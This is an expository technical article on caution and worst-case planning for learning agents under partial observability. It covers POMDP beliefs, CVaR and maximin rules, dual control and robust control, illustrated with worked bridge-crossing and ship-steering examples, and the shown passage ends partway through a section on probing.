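# Worst-case planning and caution in learning agents that cannot see the full state

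## Hidden state, belief and the meanings of caution

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from experience to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. A delivery robot may gain points for each parcel and lose points for each collision. Many agents see only part of their situation. The robot's camera does not show ice under fresh snow, and a poker program does not see the other players' cards. Such an agent acts on an estimate of what it cannot see, and sometimes a wrong estimate loses the agent far more reward than a right one gains.

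Designers can make an agent careful when it cannot see the full state by having it give extra weight to bad outcomes, plan for the worst situation it cannot rule out, or ask a human for help. (In control theory, "caution" has a narrower meaning: a controller acts less strongly when its estimates are poor.) An agent with none of these mechanisms can also act carefully because doing so helps it achieve its objective. Telling these cases apart requires specifying exactly what the agent does not see, what it believes, and which quantity it maximises.

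### States, observations and beliefs

The standard model of a fully visible task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the world is in some state $s$. The agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $R(s,a)$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation. The return is the total reward from one run, usually with later rewards discounted, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Because chance affects the return, the usual goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all possible runs.

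In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent does not see the state but receives an observation $o$, which has probability $O(s',a,o)$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought this model from operations research into artificial intelligence. Its opening example is a robot in an office building with corridors that look alike. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but unable to tell which.

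Suppose an agent comes to an old bridge that is rotten with probability 0.05. Crossing gives a reward of 10 if the bridge is sound and −100 if it is rotten, while a detour gives a reward of 2. The agent can also inspect the bridge first, which reduces the reward by 1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. The hidden state is whether the bridge is rotten, and the observation is the result of the inspection, good or bad.

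To use the reading, the agent needs a belief: a probability $b(s)$ for every state it might be in. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each new state, based on the old belief and the action. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

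Inspecting a bridge does not change it, so only the reading changes the agent's belief. The probability that the bridge is sound and the reading is good is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the probability that it is rotten and the reading is good is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. A good reading therefore lowers the belief in rot from 5% to about 0.6%, while a bad reading raises it to about 32%. After a bad reading the bridge is still probably sound, so an agent that remembered only the most likely state would cross, even though crossing would be worth about −25 on average. This is why Kaelbling and colleagues make the belief a full distribution rather than a best guess.

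### Planning over beliefs as if they were states

An agent's history of actions and observations grows at every step, so a plan that listed a response to every possible history would soon become too large to manage. The agent can plan from its belief instead, because once it has computed the belief, the history contains no further information about the present state. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore call for the same plan.

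Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, set two conditions for a summary of this sort. It must be enough to work out the expected reward of each action, and enough to predict its own next value. The belief meets both. The expected reward of an action is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. The belief also fixes the probability of each observation, and the update formula gives the belief that follows. So the belief can serve as the state of an ordinary MDP, one that the agent sees in full. The best achievable value from belief $b$ satisfies

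$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b,a)\, V^*(b_{a,o}) \Big]$$

where $b_{a,o}$ is the updated belief. The gain is conceptual. As *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, notes, the change of view makes nothing cheaper to compute, but it lets theorists carry over what they know about MDPs.

Information has value because of the second term in the brackets, which makes an action's value depend partly on the beliefs it leads to. Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to the bridge being rotten. Crossing is then worth 10 − 110$p$ and the detour 2. Inspecting, and then crossing only on a good reading, is worth 8.2 − 17.4$p$. The best plan is to cross at once if $p$ is below about 0.019, inspect if it is between there and about 0.36, and take the detour if it is higher. At $p$ = 0.05, crossing is worth 4.5, the detour 2 and inspecting 7.33.

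The agent in this calculation is not risk-averse. It maximises its average reward, and it still gives up some reward to inspect. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the same point with a tiger behind one of two doors. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening, which is right 85% of the time. An agent with no idea where the tiger is would lose 45 on average by opening a door. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required margin rises to five.

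All of this assumes that the agent knows $T$ and $O$. Sinha and Mahajan treat that as a basic limit of the approach, since an agent that is still learning how the world works cannot apply the update formula. Learning agents instead keep an internal record such as the last few observations or the memory of a recurrent neural network (a network that passes a running summary forward from step to step).

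Xiao (2026), in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, tested one such design on a toy task. The agent sees noisy readings of a hidden label, and the amount of noise is also hidden and varies between runs. It can guess the label, scoring +1 if right and −1 if wrong, or wait for another reading at a penalty of 0.05. A network that tracked a running average and a running measure of uncertainty waited longer as the noise rose. It scored about the same as a recurrent network without the explicit uncertainty (0.919 against 0.924 on familiar noise levels, 0.650 against 0.643 on harsher ones). With three training runs per design, neither difference means much. The waiting is more interesting because it came from training for average return, without any explicit requirement to be careful.

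### An unknown model is a hidden state that never changes

Suppose now that the agent does not know what share of the region's bridges are rotten. This share is a fact about the world that affects the agent's rewards and that the agent cannot observe, so it fits the definition of hidden state. It is unusual only in that it stays the same from step to step.

The agent can also hold a belief about the share of rotten bridges. If that belief is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19 (roughly, the weight of one rotten bridge and nineteen sound ones), the average chance of rot is 0.05, and each bridge the agent learns about adds one to the matching parameter. Learning of one more rotten bridge raises the chance to 2 in 21, and the value of crossing blind drops from 4.5 to about −0.5, below the value of the detour. Learning instead of 32 sound bridges in a row lowers the chance to 1 in 52.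 That change in belief, with no change in goal, is enough to make the agent cross without inspecting if it considers only the next bridge.

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, describe the general construction, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. The agent starts with a prior over the unknown transition probabilities $\mathcal{P}$ and updates it on the history $h$, so that $P(\mathcal{P} \mid h) \propto P(h \mid \mathcal{P})\,P(\mathcal{P})$. The state of the new problem is the pair $\langle s,h\rangle$, the visible state together with the history. The chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the average over all models the agent still entertains:

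$$\int \mathcal{P}(s,a,s')\, P(\mathcal{P} \mid h)\, d\mathcal{P}$$

Nothing in this enlarged problem is unknown, so it is solvable in principle. The solution is the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected return under the agent's belief and accounts for the value of what the agent will learn along the way. Its expected return cannot exceed that of an agent that knew the true model from the start. It is typically lower early on because the agent must first explore, as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

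Exact solutions are feasible only for the simplest problems, because the number of possible histories grows too fast. Guez and colleagues approximate them with a planner that repeatedly draws a model from the current belief and simulates a run in it, averaging the results over a search tree. They prove that this procedure converges to the Bayes-optimal policy.

Work of this kind mostly concerns agents that keep learning as they act. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, applied the idea to agents that have finished training and must cope with new situations. They showed that limited training turns even a fully visible task into a POMDP. In their example, a robot zookeeper must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. The map shows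 exactly where the otters are, so nothing is formally hidden. But a robot that has seen only a few maps may misread a new one, so the otters' location is hidden from it in practice. It could read the map perfectly in every training zoo, so ordinary training teaches it to trust maps.

In the epistemic POMDP, each run begins by drawing one environment from those consistent with the training data. The environment stays fixed throughout the run, and the agent never sees which one it got. If the prior is right, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time.

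In one experiment, an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture. It lost a point for each wrong answer and could keep guessing until it was right. A standard deep-learning agent (DQN) learned to give one fixed answer per picture, and when that answer was wrong on a new picture, it kept repeating it. It would have scored much better by trying the labels in order of likelihood. But its first answer was always right on the training pictures, so training never rewarded it for having a second one ready.

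Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the Bayes-optimal policy may take actions that are wrong in every environment the agent considers possible. Inspecting the bridge is one such action. If the agent knew the bridge was sound it would cross, and if it knew the bridge was rotten it would take the detour, so it would have no need to inspect in either case. Training on cases where the agent can already work out the answer therefore gives it no reason to learn to check.

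As a remedy, they trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalised each for differing from the combined policy. On four video games with 200 training levels each, this beat PPO, a standard method, on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. On a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO ended up worse on new mazes than the random policy it had started from.

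### Chance, ignorance and ambiguity

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of an automated taxi to separate two sources of uncertainty. At the start of the day the taxi does not know which roads are busy, but this epistemic uncertainty shrinks as it drives around. Traffic lights and pedestrians also delay the taxi at random, and this aleatoric uncertainty remains however well the taxi knows the city. The worst journeys combine delays from both sources, such as a busy road and a run of red lights.

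An agent has reason to gather information when its uncertainty is epistemic, but it can only accept or avoid aleatoric uncertainty. This difference matters even when the probability of failure and the expected return are the same. Suppose that each crossing of the bridge failed at random with probability 0.05, whatever the state of the timber. Crossing would still be worth 4.5, but an inspection would not help predict a failure, so an agent that maximised expected return would cross without one.

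In both cases the agent has definite probabilities to work with, whereas under ambiguity it has none that it can justify. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) traces the distinction to the economist Frank Knight, who separated risk, where the odds can be calculated, from situations where nobody can determine them. If one survey put the share of rotten bridges at 1% and another at 30%, and the agent had no reason to trust either more, its uncertainty about the share would be ambiguity in this sense.

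A Bayesian would reply that the agent should put a probability on each survey, which turns the problem back into ordinary epistemic uncertainty. But people do not behave this way, as Daniel Ellsberg argued using thought experiments. Suppose people can win a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two boxes, one with a known mix of red and green marbles and the other with an unknown mix. They tend to choose the known box, and they still choose it if the prize is for green. A single belief about the unknown box cannot explain both choices, because if red is less likely there than in the known box, green must be more likely. Holding several beliefs can explain both choices, if people judge each box by the belief least favourable to it.

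Researchers disagree about whether an agent should plan for the least favourable belief in a set. Grau-Moya and colleagues report one view that an agent is irrational if it cannot settle on a belief, and another that it is not sensible to act confidently on an invented belief. The disagreement matters less as the agent gathers evidence, because with enough observations the beliefs in the set converge and the least favourable one is no worse than the rest.

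### Expected return, CVaR and maximin

An agent that maximises expected return is risk-neutral: two plans with the same average are equally good to it, however widely their results vary. A risk-averse agent prefers the less variable plan. One common way to build such an agent is to replace the average over all outcomes with the average over the worst of them, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a return $Z$ and a fraction $\alpha$,

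$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u(Z)\,du$$

where $\text{VaR}_u(Z)$, the value at risk, is the smallest return $z$ such that the chance of getting $z$ or less is at least $u$. With $\alpha$ = 0.10 this is the average return over the worst 10% of cases. With $\alpha$ = 1 it is the ordinary expected return.

Averaging over the worst 10% of outcomes needs care here because the bridge has only a few possible outcomes. Inspecting and then crossing on a good reading ends in one of three ways: −101 with probability 0.005 (rotten, and the inspection missed it), 1 with probability 0.14 (a bad reading and a detour), and 9 with probability 0.855. The worst 10% includes all of the first outcome's probability and 0.095 of the second's, so the average is (0.005 × −101 + 0.095 × 1) / 0.10 = −4.1.

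The average over the worst 10% should split the outcome at the 10% mark, counting only enough of it to fill the 10%. For crossing blind, this gives −45. Averaging every outcome at or below the mark, without splitting any, gives 4.5, because the mark falls at a return of 10 and the average then includes every outcome. Crossing would then look like the best plan for a supposedly risk-averse agent. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) showed that the version with splitting keeps the desirable properties of a risk measure, and that the version without it can lose them when single outcomes have nonzero probability.

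CVaR also has a worst-case reading, in which guarding against bad luck is equivalent to guarding against wrong probabilities. Rigter and colleagues describe it as the expected return after an opponent has distorted the probabilities. The opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $1/\alpha$, and the total must remain one. At 10%, the opponent can raise the chance of the disaster from 0.005 to 0.05 and put the remaining 0.95 on the outcome worth 1, which again gives an average of −4.1.

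A maximin agent lists the possibilities it takes seriously, finds each policy's value in the possibility worst for that policy, and picks the policy whose worst-case value is highest. Theorists often describe the minimum as the move of an imagined opponent called nature. The choice depends on what the list contains, which may be states, beliefs, or models of the world. A list of models is called an uncertainty set.

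If the planner considers the worst of the bridge's two possible states, the detour is the better choice. Inspecting a rotten bridge is worth −9.2 on average, and −101 if the reading is also the worst possible. If the planner instead considers the worst probability of rot between 0.01 and 0.30, that probability is 0.30. Inspecting is then worth 2.98, which is better than the detour.

| Rule | Cross | Inspect, cross on a good reading | Detour | Choice |
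|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 4.5 | 7.33 | 2 | Inspect |
| CVaR, worst 25% | −12 | 2.32 | 2 | Inspect |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −45 | −4.1 | 2 | Detour |
| Maximin over the bridge's two states | −100 | −9.2 | 2 | Detour |
| Maximin over a chance of rot from 0.01 to 0.30 | −23 | 2.98 | 2 | Inspect |

### Built-in and learned caution

Watching an agent inspect the bridge reveals little about its decision rule, because an agent would inspect under three of the five rules in the table, including risk-neutrality. More risk aversion also doesn't always lead to more checking. An agent that maximises CVaR over the worst 10% never inspects this bridge, whatever the chance of rot. False and true alarms together make up at least a tenth of all readings, so the worst tenth of its outcomes would average at most 1 if it inspected, while taking the detour without inspecting yields 2.

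Observing how an agent's choice changes with conditions distinguishes the rules better than observing a single choice. If the chance of rot rises from 5% to 10%, the risk-neutral agent still inspects, while the agent that guards against the worst 25% of outcomes switches to the detour. If the upper limit on the possible chance of rot rises from 30% to 40%, the maximin agent also switches to the detour, but a Bayesian agent whose average estimate stays at 5% does not change its choice.

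Knowing every choice an agent would make does not tell us how it came to make them. A designer can make the agent careful by writing a CVaR or a minimum into the quantity it maximises. An agent that maximises plain average reward can also become careful, because haste lowered its reward during training.

Grau-Moya and colleagues argue for taking the second route seriously. They point out that a cyclist may ride more carefully after an accident, which is much easier to explain if caution comes from experience than if it is a fixed trait. They also draw on earlier findings that an agent with memory, trained for average reward across many tasks, can come to act like a Bayes-optimal one. Such an agent is neutral towards both risk and ambiguity, so it will inspect bridges only when doing so raises its average reward.

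Whether caution is built in or learned matters most in situations that the designer did not foresee and training did not include. A built-in rule still applies there, but it guards only against the possibilities on the agent's list. Learned caution is not limited to a list, but it appears only if the new situation affects the agent the way dangerous situations in training did, which only experiments can determine.

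## Caution and robustness in control theory

Control theory is the engineering study of how to keep a system, such as an engine or a ship, close to a desired state. Control theorists usually minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, which changes only the sign. When nobody knows exactly how a system responds, each action both moves the system and provides evidence about its response. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named this difficulty dual control. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, treat dual control and Bayesian reinforcement learning (planning with the unknown model as part of the hidden state) as the same idea.

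### Acting on a poor estimate

Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, works through one of the smallest problems that shows the difficulty:

$$y(t+1) = y(t) + b\,u(t) + e(t)$$

Suppose a ship is $y$ degrees off course. The action $u$ is the rudder setting, $b$ is how far one unit of rudder turns the ship in one step, and $e$ is a random push from the waves with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The controller observes $y$ but not $b$. Its belief about $b$ is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $P$.

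A certainty-equivalent controller acts as if the estimate $m$ were the true value of $b$. It applies $u = -y/m$, which would bring the ship back on course if $b$ were equal to $m$ and there were no waves. With $m = 1$ and $y = 10$, it applies −10.

A cautious controller takes $P$ into account as well. Averaged over the belief and the waves, the squared error after one step is

$$\mathbb{E}[y(t+1)^2] = (y + mu)^2 + P u^2 + \sigma^2$$

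The middle term is the price of not knowing $b$, and it grows with the square of the action. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $2m(y+mu) + 2Pu = 0$, and therefore

$$u = -\frac{m\,y}{m^2 + P}$$

With $m = 1$, $P = 1$ and $y = 10$, this controller applies −5. Ignoring the waves, its expected squared error is 50, compared with 100 for the certainty-equivalent action of −10, which is no better than leaving the rudder alone. The cautious controller is still risk-neutral about cost, since it minimises an average. It uses a smaller correction because squared error penalises a large overshoot much more than a small shortfall.

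The economist William Brainard reached the same result for economic policy in 1967. A central bank that does not know how strongly interest rates affect the economy is like the helmsman who does not know $b$. The Bank of England paper *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* summarizes Brainard's advice as working out the certainty-equivalent policy and then doing less. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) reports that Alan Blinder, a former Federal Reserve vice chair, thought this advice very wise but admitted that it does not hold in general. In that paper's model of the Australian economy, allowing for uncertainty made the best policy slightly more active for most kinds of shock. Policymakers have a reason to do less when they are unsure how strongly a policy works, but they may have a reason to correct an error sooner when they are unsure how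 fast it will grow if left alone.

### How caution can stop an agent learning

Suppose now that $m$ is 0.1 and $P$ is still 1. The controller has almost no idea which way the rudder turns the ship. The cautious rule then applies −0.99 to an error of 10 degrees. After each step the variance of the belief about $b$ becomes

$$P' = \frac{P\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + P u^2}$$

so a weak action leaves it almost unchanged. In a rough sea, with $\sigma$ = 10, the two rules compare as follows.

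| Estimate $m$ | Rule | Action | Expected squared error, without waves | Variance of $b$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certainty-equivalent | −10 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Cautious | −5 | 50 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | Certainty-equivalent | −100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | Cautious | −0.99 | 99 | 0.99 |

In the last row, the controller has learned almost nothing, so it has the same reason to barely act at the next step. If $b$ also drifts over time, $P$ rises between measurements and the action shrinks further. Control theorists call this turn-off. The certainty-equivalent controller avoids it only because its large overshoots happen to be informative.

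Turn-off need not be permanent. The waves keep pushing the ship, and once it is 100 degrees off course, the cautious rule applies an action of −9.9, which is enough to halve the variance. But the error has to grow tenfold before the controller learns anything useful. If $m$ is exactly zero, the cautious action is zero however large the error becomes, so the controller never learns.

### Paying to learn

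The cautious rule is optimal when only the next step counts. Its expected squared error at that step is $y^2P/(m^2+P) + \sigma^2$, which is lower when $P$ is small compared with $m^2$. A controller with at least two steps left can therefore gain by applying a stronger action now to improve the estimate it will use later. This is called probing, and a controller that weighs the benefit of probing against the squared error it adds at the current step is a dual controller.

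Even with two steps, the exact solution has no closed form. Klenske and Hennig estimated it by sampling possible values of $b$ and of the noise. In their example, the expected cost was lowest at two actions, one on each side of zero, and had a local maximum at zero, so doing nothing was worse than a moderate push in either direction.

In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information in the Control of Uncertain Systems*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) split the expected cost of an action into three parts. The first is the cost if the estimates were right. The second, the caution term, rises with the strength of the action, because a strong action makes the next state less predictable when the gain $b$ is uncertain. The third, the probing term, falls as the action gets stronger, because a strong action leads to a better estimate. In one two-step problem, the need for caution outweighed the benefit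 of probing. The certainty-equivalent first action was 2.53, while the true optimum, which they found by simulation, was 1.63, and their approximate dual controller applied 1.33.

When the prior mean of $b$ was zero, however, the certainty-equivalent controller, the cautious one and two adaptive methods from the economics literature all applied a first action of 0, at an average cost of 24.10 over 10,000 simulated runs. The best first action was 1.67, which cut the cost to 17.60. The approximate dual controller probed too much, applying 2.40 at a cost of 18.70.

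That case was unusual, though. In five of the seven problems that Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated, the cautious controller's cost was within half a percent of the optimum. Actions taken to reduce the error also revealed something about $b$, and with only two steps there was little time to use any further information. Probing helps most when the estimate gives no reason to act and many decisions remain.

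In the numerical solutions Åström describes for longer horizons, all three controllers agree when the estimate is accurate. When the estimate is poor and the error is moderate, the dual controller acts more strongly than the other two. When the error is large, it behaves much like the cautious controller, presumably because correcting a large error already produces plenty of information. In a simulation in which $b$ changed sign partway through, the dual controller switched between caution and probing and kept the error under control. Cervin (1998), in *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, approximated the solution for a changing $b$ with a small neural network and found that it did much better than both simpler rules.

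For larger systems the exact calculation is as impractical as exact Bayes-adaptive planning, so engineers modify the cautious controller. The lecture slides for DTU's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025) list the usual modifications, which include putting a limit on the uncertainty, adding a reward for information to the objective, and adding small disturbances to the action. These prevent turn-off, but they don't in general give the optimal amount of probing.

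### When the estimate is enough

Suppose instead that the helmsman knows $b$ exactly but has only a noisy compass. Turning the rudder shifts the true heading by a known amount, so it doesn't change the uncertainty about the heading. Probing therefore gains nothing, and there is no $Pu^2$ term to make a strong action riskier than a weak one.

This is a simple case of the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, in which the system is known and linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. In the optimal controller, a Kalman filter computes the average of the belief about the hidden state, and a separate feedback rule acts on that average as if it were the true state. Certainty equivalence is optimal here, although it was a poor rule when $b$ was unknown.

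Bar-Shalom and Tse argued in 1974 that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal exactly when actions cannot affect the accuracy of later estimates. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts that Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in half of the proof. In their counterexample, actions affect the accuracy of later estimates, but certainty equivalence is still optimal.

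Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, explain how this can happen in a single decision. They study observations equal to an unknown parameter times the action, plus noise. A stronger action always yields more information, but the information matters only if it changes the expected future cost $J(m,P)$. A measurement lowers $P$ and at the same time spreads out the values that $m$ might take next. The two effects cancel when $J$ satisfies a heat equation, here

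$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial P} = \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial m^2}$$

For example, $J = m^2 + P$ satisfies the equation. This is the expected square of the unknown parameter, and learning about the parameter does not change it on average. If $J = P$, so that the future cost is the remaining uncertainty, the equation fails and probing lowers the expected future cost. Wang and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, any future cost splits into a part that gives no reason to probe and a part that accounts for all of the incentive to probe.

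### Optimal controllers with no safety margin

The LQG controller is optimal if the model is exactly right. Engineers also want to know its stability margin, which is how wrong the model can be before the controlled system becomes unstable, meaning errors grow instead of dying out.

An optimal linear-quadratic controller that sees the whole state has a generous stability margin. The system stays stable even if the actuator (the motor or rudder that carries out the action) is half as strong as the model says, or many times stronger. In the 1970s it was an open question whether any such guarantee survived when a Kalman filter had to estimate the state. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that none does.

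Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one actuator and one noisy measurement. Let $q$ be the weight on state errors in the cost and $s$ the strength of the random disturbances, and suppose the real actuator is $g$ times as strong as the model says. The system is unstable whenever

$$g > 1 + \frac{1}{df}, \qquad f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}, \quad d = 2+\sqrt{4+s}$$

With $q = s = 1$, an actuator 5.6% too strong makes the closed loop unstable. With $q = s = 1000$, the limit falls to about 0.09%, and raising $q$ and $s$ further makes it arbitrarily small.

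The weak point is the filter, which predicts the effect of each action from the assumed actuator strength, so a stronger actuator makes its estimates wrong. The controller then acts on those estimates and produces further errors. A large $q$ makes the controller react strongly to the estimate, and a large $s$ makes the filter react strongly to the measurements. Doyle remarks that engineers had often used these settings to try to make a design less sensitive.

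Learning a controller does not avoid this fragility. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) describes a discrete-time version of Doyle's example in which the optimal controller is stable only if the actuator has between 98.02% and 100.07% of its assumed strength. If a reinforcement learning agent is trained to minimize average cost in a simulator with a fixed actuator, more training brings it closer to this controller, and perfect training reaches it.

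A belief over hidden states protects against uncertainty about the state, but not against errors in the model that produced the belief. A designer could in principle include the actuator's strength in the hidden state too, but would still be assuming that some other part of the model is correct.

How much this matters for a learned model depends on the system. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that an LQG controller designed from an estimated model stabilises the real system if the model error is below a threshold. The extra cost is then at most proportional to the square of the error. This is compatible with Doyle's result because the threshold varies between systems and is tiny for fragile ones.

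Getting below a tiny threshold takes a lot of data. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, prove a lower limit on the extra cost of any method that turns recorded data into a fixed linear controller. The limit depends on how steeply the cost rises when the model's parameters are wrong, and on how much the data reveal about those parameters. The limit is high in variants of Doyle's example. Giving the agent a longer history of observations, a standard remedy for partial observability in reinforcement learning, cannot bring the extra cost below this limit. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing experiments that measure the parameters the task is most sensitive to, or redesigning the system, for instance with a better sensor.

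### A game against disturbances

One response to Doyle's result was H-infinity control, which engineers developed in the 1980s. It drops the assumption that disturbances are random and lets an opponent choose them. The controller picks actions $u$ to make the following quantity small, and the opponent picks disturbances $w$ to make it large:

$$\sum_t \left(|x_t|^2 + |u_t|^2\right) - \gamma^2 \sum_t |w_t|^2$$

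Here $x$ is the state, and $\gamma$ sets the opponent's penalty for large disturbances. If a system starts at rest and its controller keeps this quantity at or below zero, then for any disturbance the total cost is at most $\gamma^2$ times the total squared disturbance. The name H-infinity refers to the norm that measures this worst-case amplification.

The guarantee also covers some model errors. If the real actuator is stronger than modeled, the difference acts like a disturbance whose size depends on the controller's actions. LQG design does not account for this because it assumes that disturbances are independent of the actions. In the H-infinity game, the opponent may choose any disturbance, including one that depends on the actions. If the model error feeds back less than $1/\gamma$ of the signal that drives it, its effect shrinks with each pass around the loop and the system stays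 stable.

A one-step version shows how the opponent changes the controller's behaviour. In the ship example, let $b = 1$ be known exactly, the error be 10, and the penalty for using the rudder be $u^2$. With ordinary random waves, the best action is −5, which minimises $u^2 + (10+u)^2$. Now let an opponent choose the wave $w$ with a penalty of $2w^2$, so that $\gamma^2 = 2$. If the controller leaves an error $z = 10 + u$, the opponent's best reply is to add a wave of size $z$ in the same direction. The controller therefore minimises $u^2 + 2z^2$, and its best action is −6.67.

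Caution and robustness can have opposite effects on steering, even on a ship with one rudder. This kind of worst-case planning makes the controller steer harder, because the opponent acts like an extra penalty on any remaining error. Uncertainty about $b$ made it steer more gently, because that uncertainty acts like an extra penalty on steering.

A designer cannot make the opponent arbitrarily strong. If $\gamma^2$ were below 1 in this example, the opponent could make the result infinitely bad with ever larger waves, and no action would be better than another. Some systems also have poor margins under every possible controller, so H-infinity design cannot improve them enough. Lee and colleagues give as examples ill-conditioned systems and certain systems whose measurements poorly reveal the unstable part of the state.

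### Exponential cost

Another line of work reached the same game from risk aversion. Howard and Matheson introduced a criterion in which the controller minimises the average of an exponential of the total cost $C$, and *Risk-sensitive control, single controller games and linear programming* (2023) credits Jacobson with bringing it into control theory and Whittle with making it widely known. It is convenient to take a logarithm afterwards:

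$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta C}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[C] + \frac{\theta}{2}\,\text{Var}(C)$$

The approximation holds for small $\theta$. The controller is risk-averse when $\theta$ is positive, because the criterion then penalizes variability in cost, and risk-seeking when $\theta$ is negative. As $\theta$ approaches zero, the criterion becomes the ordinary average cost.

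The link to a game comes from an exact identity, which Borkar (2021), in *Linear and Dynamic Programs for Risk-Sensitive Cost Minimization*, calls the most popular approach to such problems. For positive $\theta$,

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[e^{\theta C}\right] = \max_{p'} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{p'}[C] - \frac{1}{\theta}\,\text{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) \right\}$$

An opponent replaces the true probabilities $p$ with worse ones, $p'$, and incurs a penalty that grows with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them. The opponent in CVaR has a fixed limit on how far it can raise each probability, whereas this one can raise them further if it accepts a larger penalty.

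In the linear-quadratic case, the opponent's best distortion amounts to pushing the system with a disturbance, and the resulting controller is the H-infinity controller. In the ship example, if the waves have variance 1, the exponential criterion with $\theta = 0.25$ equals $u^2 + 2z^2$ plus a constant. The game with $\gamma^2 = 2$ also gives $u^2 + 2z^2$, so the best action is again −6.67. For waves of variance $\sigma^2$, the two criteria match when $\gamma^2 = 1/(2\theta\sigma^2)$. The limit on the opponent's strength also carries over, because with variance 1 the average of the exponential is infinite for every action when $\theta$ is 0.5 or more.

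As with CVaR, a risk-averse controller that treats its probabilities as correct can act exactly like one that allows for errors in its model.

### What replaces the belief

When the state is hidden, the ordinary belief does not contain enough information for exponential cost. With an additive cost, the agent can ignore past costs because its actions can no longer change them. An exponential makes past costs multiply future ones, so the same future loss matters more if the total is already high. The agent may not know that total if past costs depended on the hidden state.

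James, Baras and Elliott solved this problem for nonlinear systems in 1994. Their controller keeps a modified belief, which they call an information state. For a problem with finitely many states, in the notation used for the POMDP above and with $c(s,a)$ as the cost of a step, it obeys

$$q_{t+1}(s') = O(s',a,o) \sum_s T(s,a,s')\, e^{\theta c(s,a)}\, q_t(s)$$

This is Bayes' rule with an extra factor, $e^{\theta c(s,a)}$, and without the final division that makes the weights sum to one. The weight on each possible state reflects both its probability and the costs the agent would have incurred on the way there. *Information States in Control Theory* (2014) gives the continuous-time version and shows that a planner can use these weights as the state of a fully observable problem, just as a risk-neutral planner uses the belief.

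Suppose the evidence gives a pump a 50% chance of having a hidden leak. A leak would already have cost 4, and a sound pump nothing. With $\theta = 0.5$, the leak gets a weight of $0.5 \times e^2 = 3.69$ and the sound pump a weight of 0.5. After rescaling, the controller plans as if the chance of a leak were 88% rather than 50%.

Estimation and control are therefore no longer separate. In the LQG problem an engineer can build the filter without knowing the cost, but here two controllers with the same data but different costs need different information states. James, Baras and Elliott also studied the limit in which the noise becomes very small and the risk aversion grows to match. In that limit the sum over past states becomes a maximum, and the information state records, for each possible current state, the worst history that could have led there. *iRiSC* (2021) builds on Jacobson's and Whittle's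 results to handle nonlinear systems with imperfect observations.

### Probing with a worst-case guarantee

H-infinity control with a fixed feedback rule can tolerate a moderately wrong $b$, but not a $b$ of unknown sign. Without waves, the rule $u = -ky$ multiplies the error by $1 - bk$ at each step. The error shrinks for $b = 1$ only if $k$ is between 0 and 2, and for $b = -1$ only if $k$ is between −2 and 0. No single $k$ works for both, so the controller has to learn.

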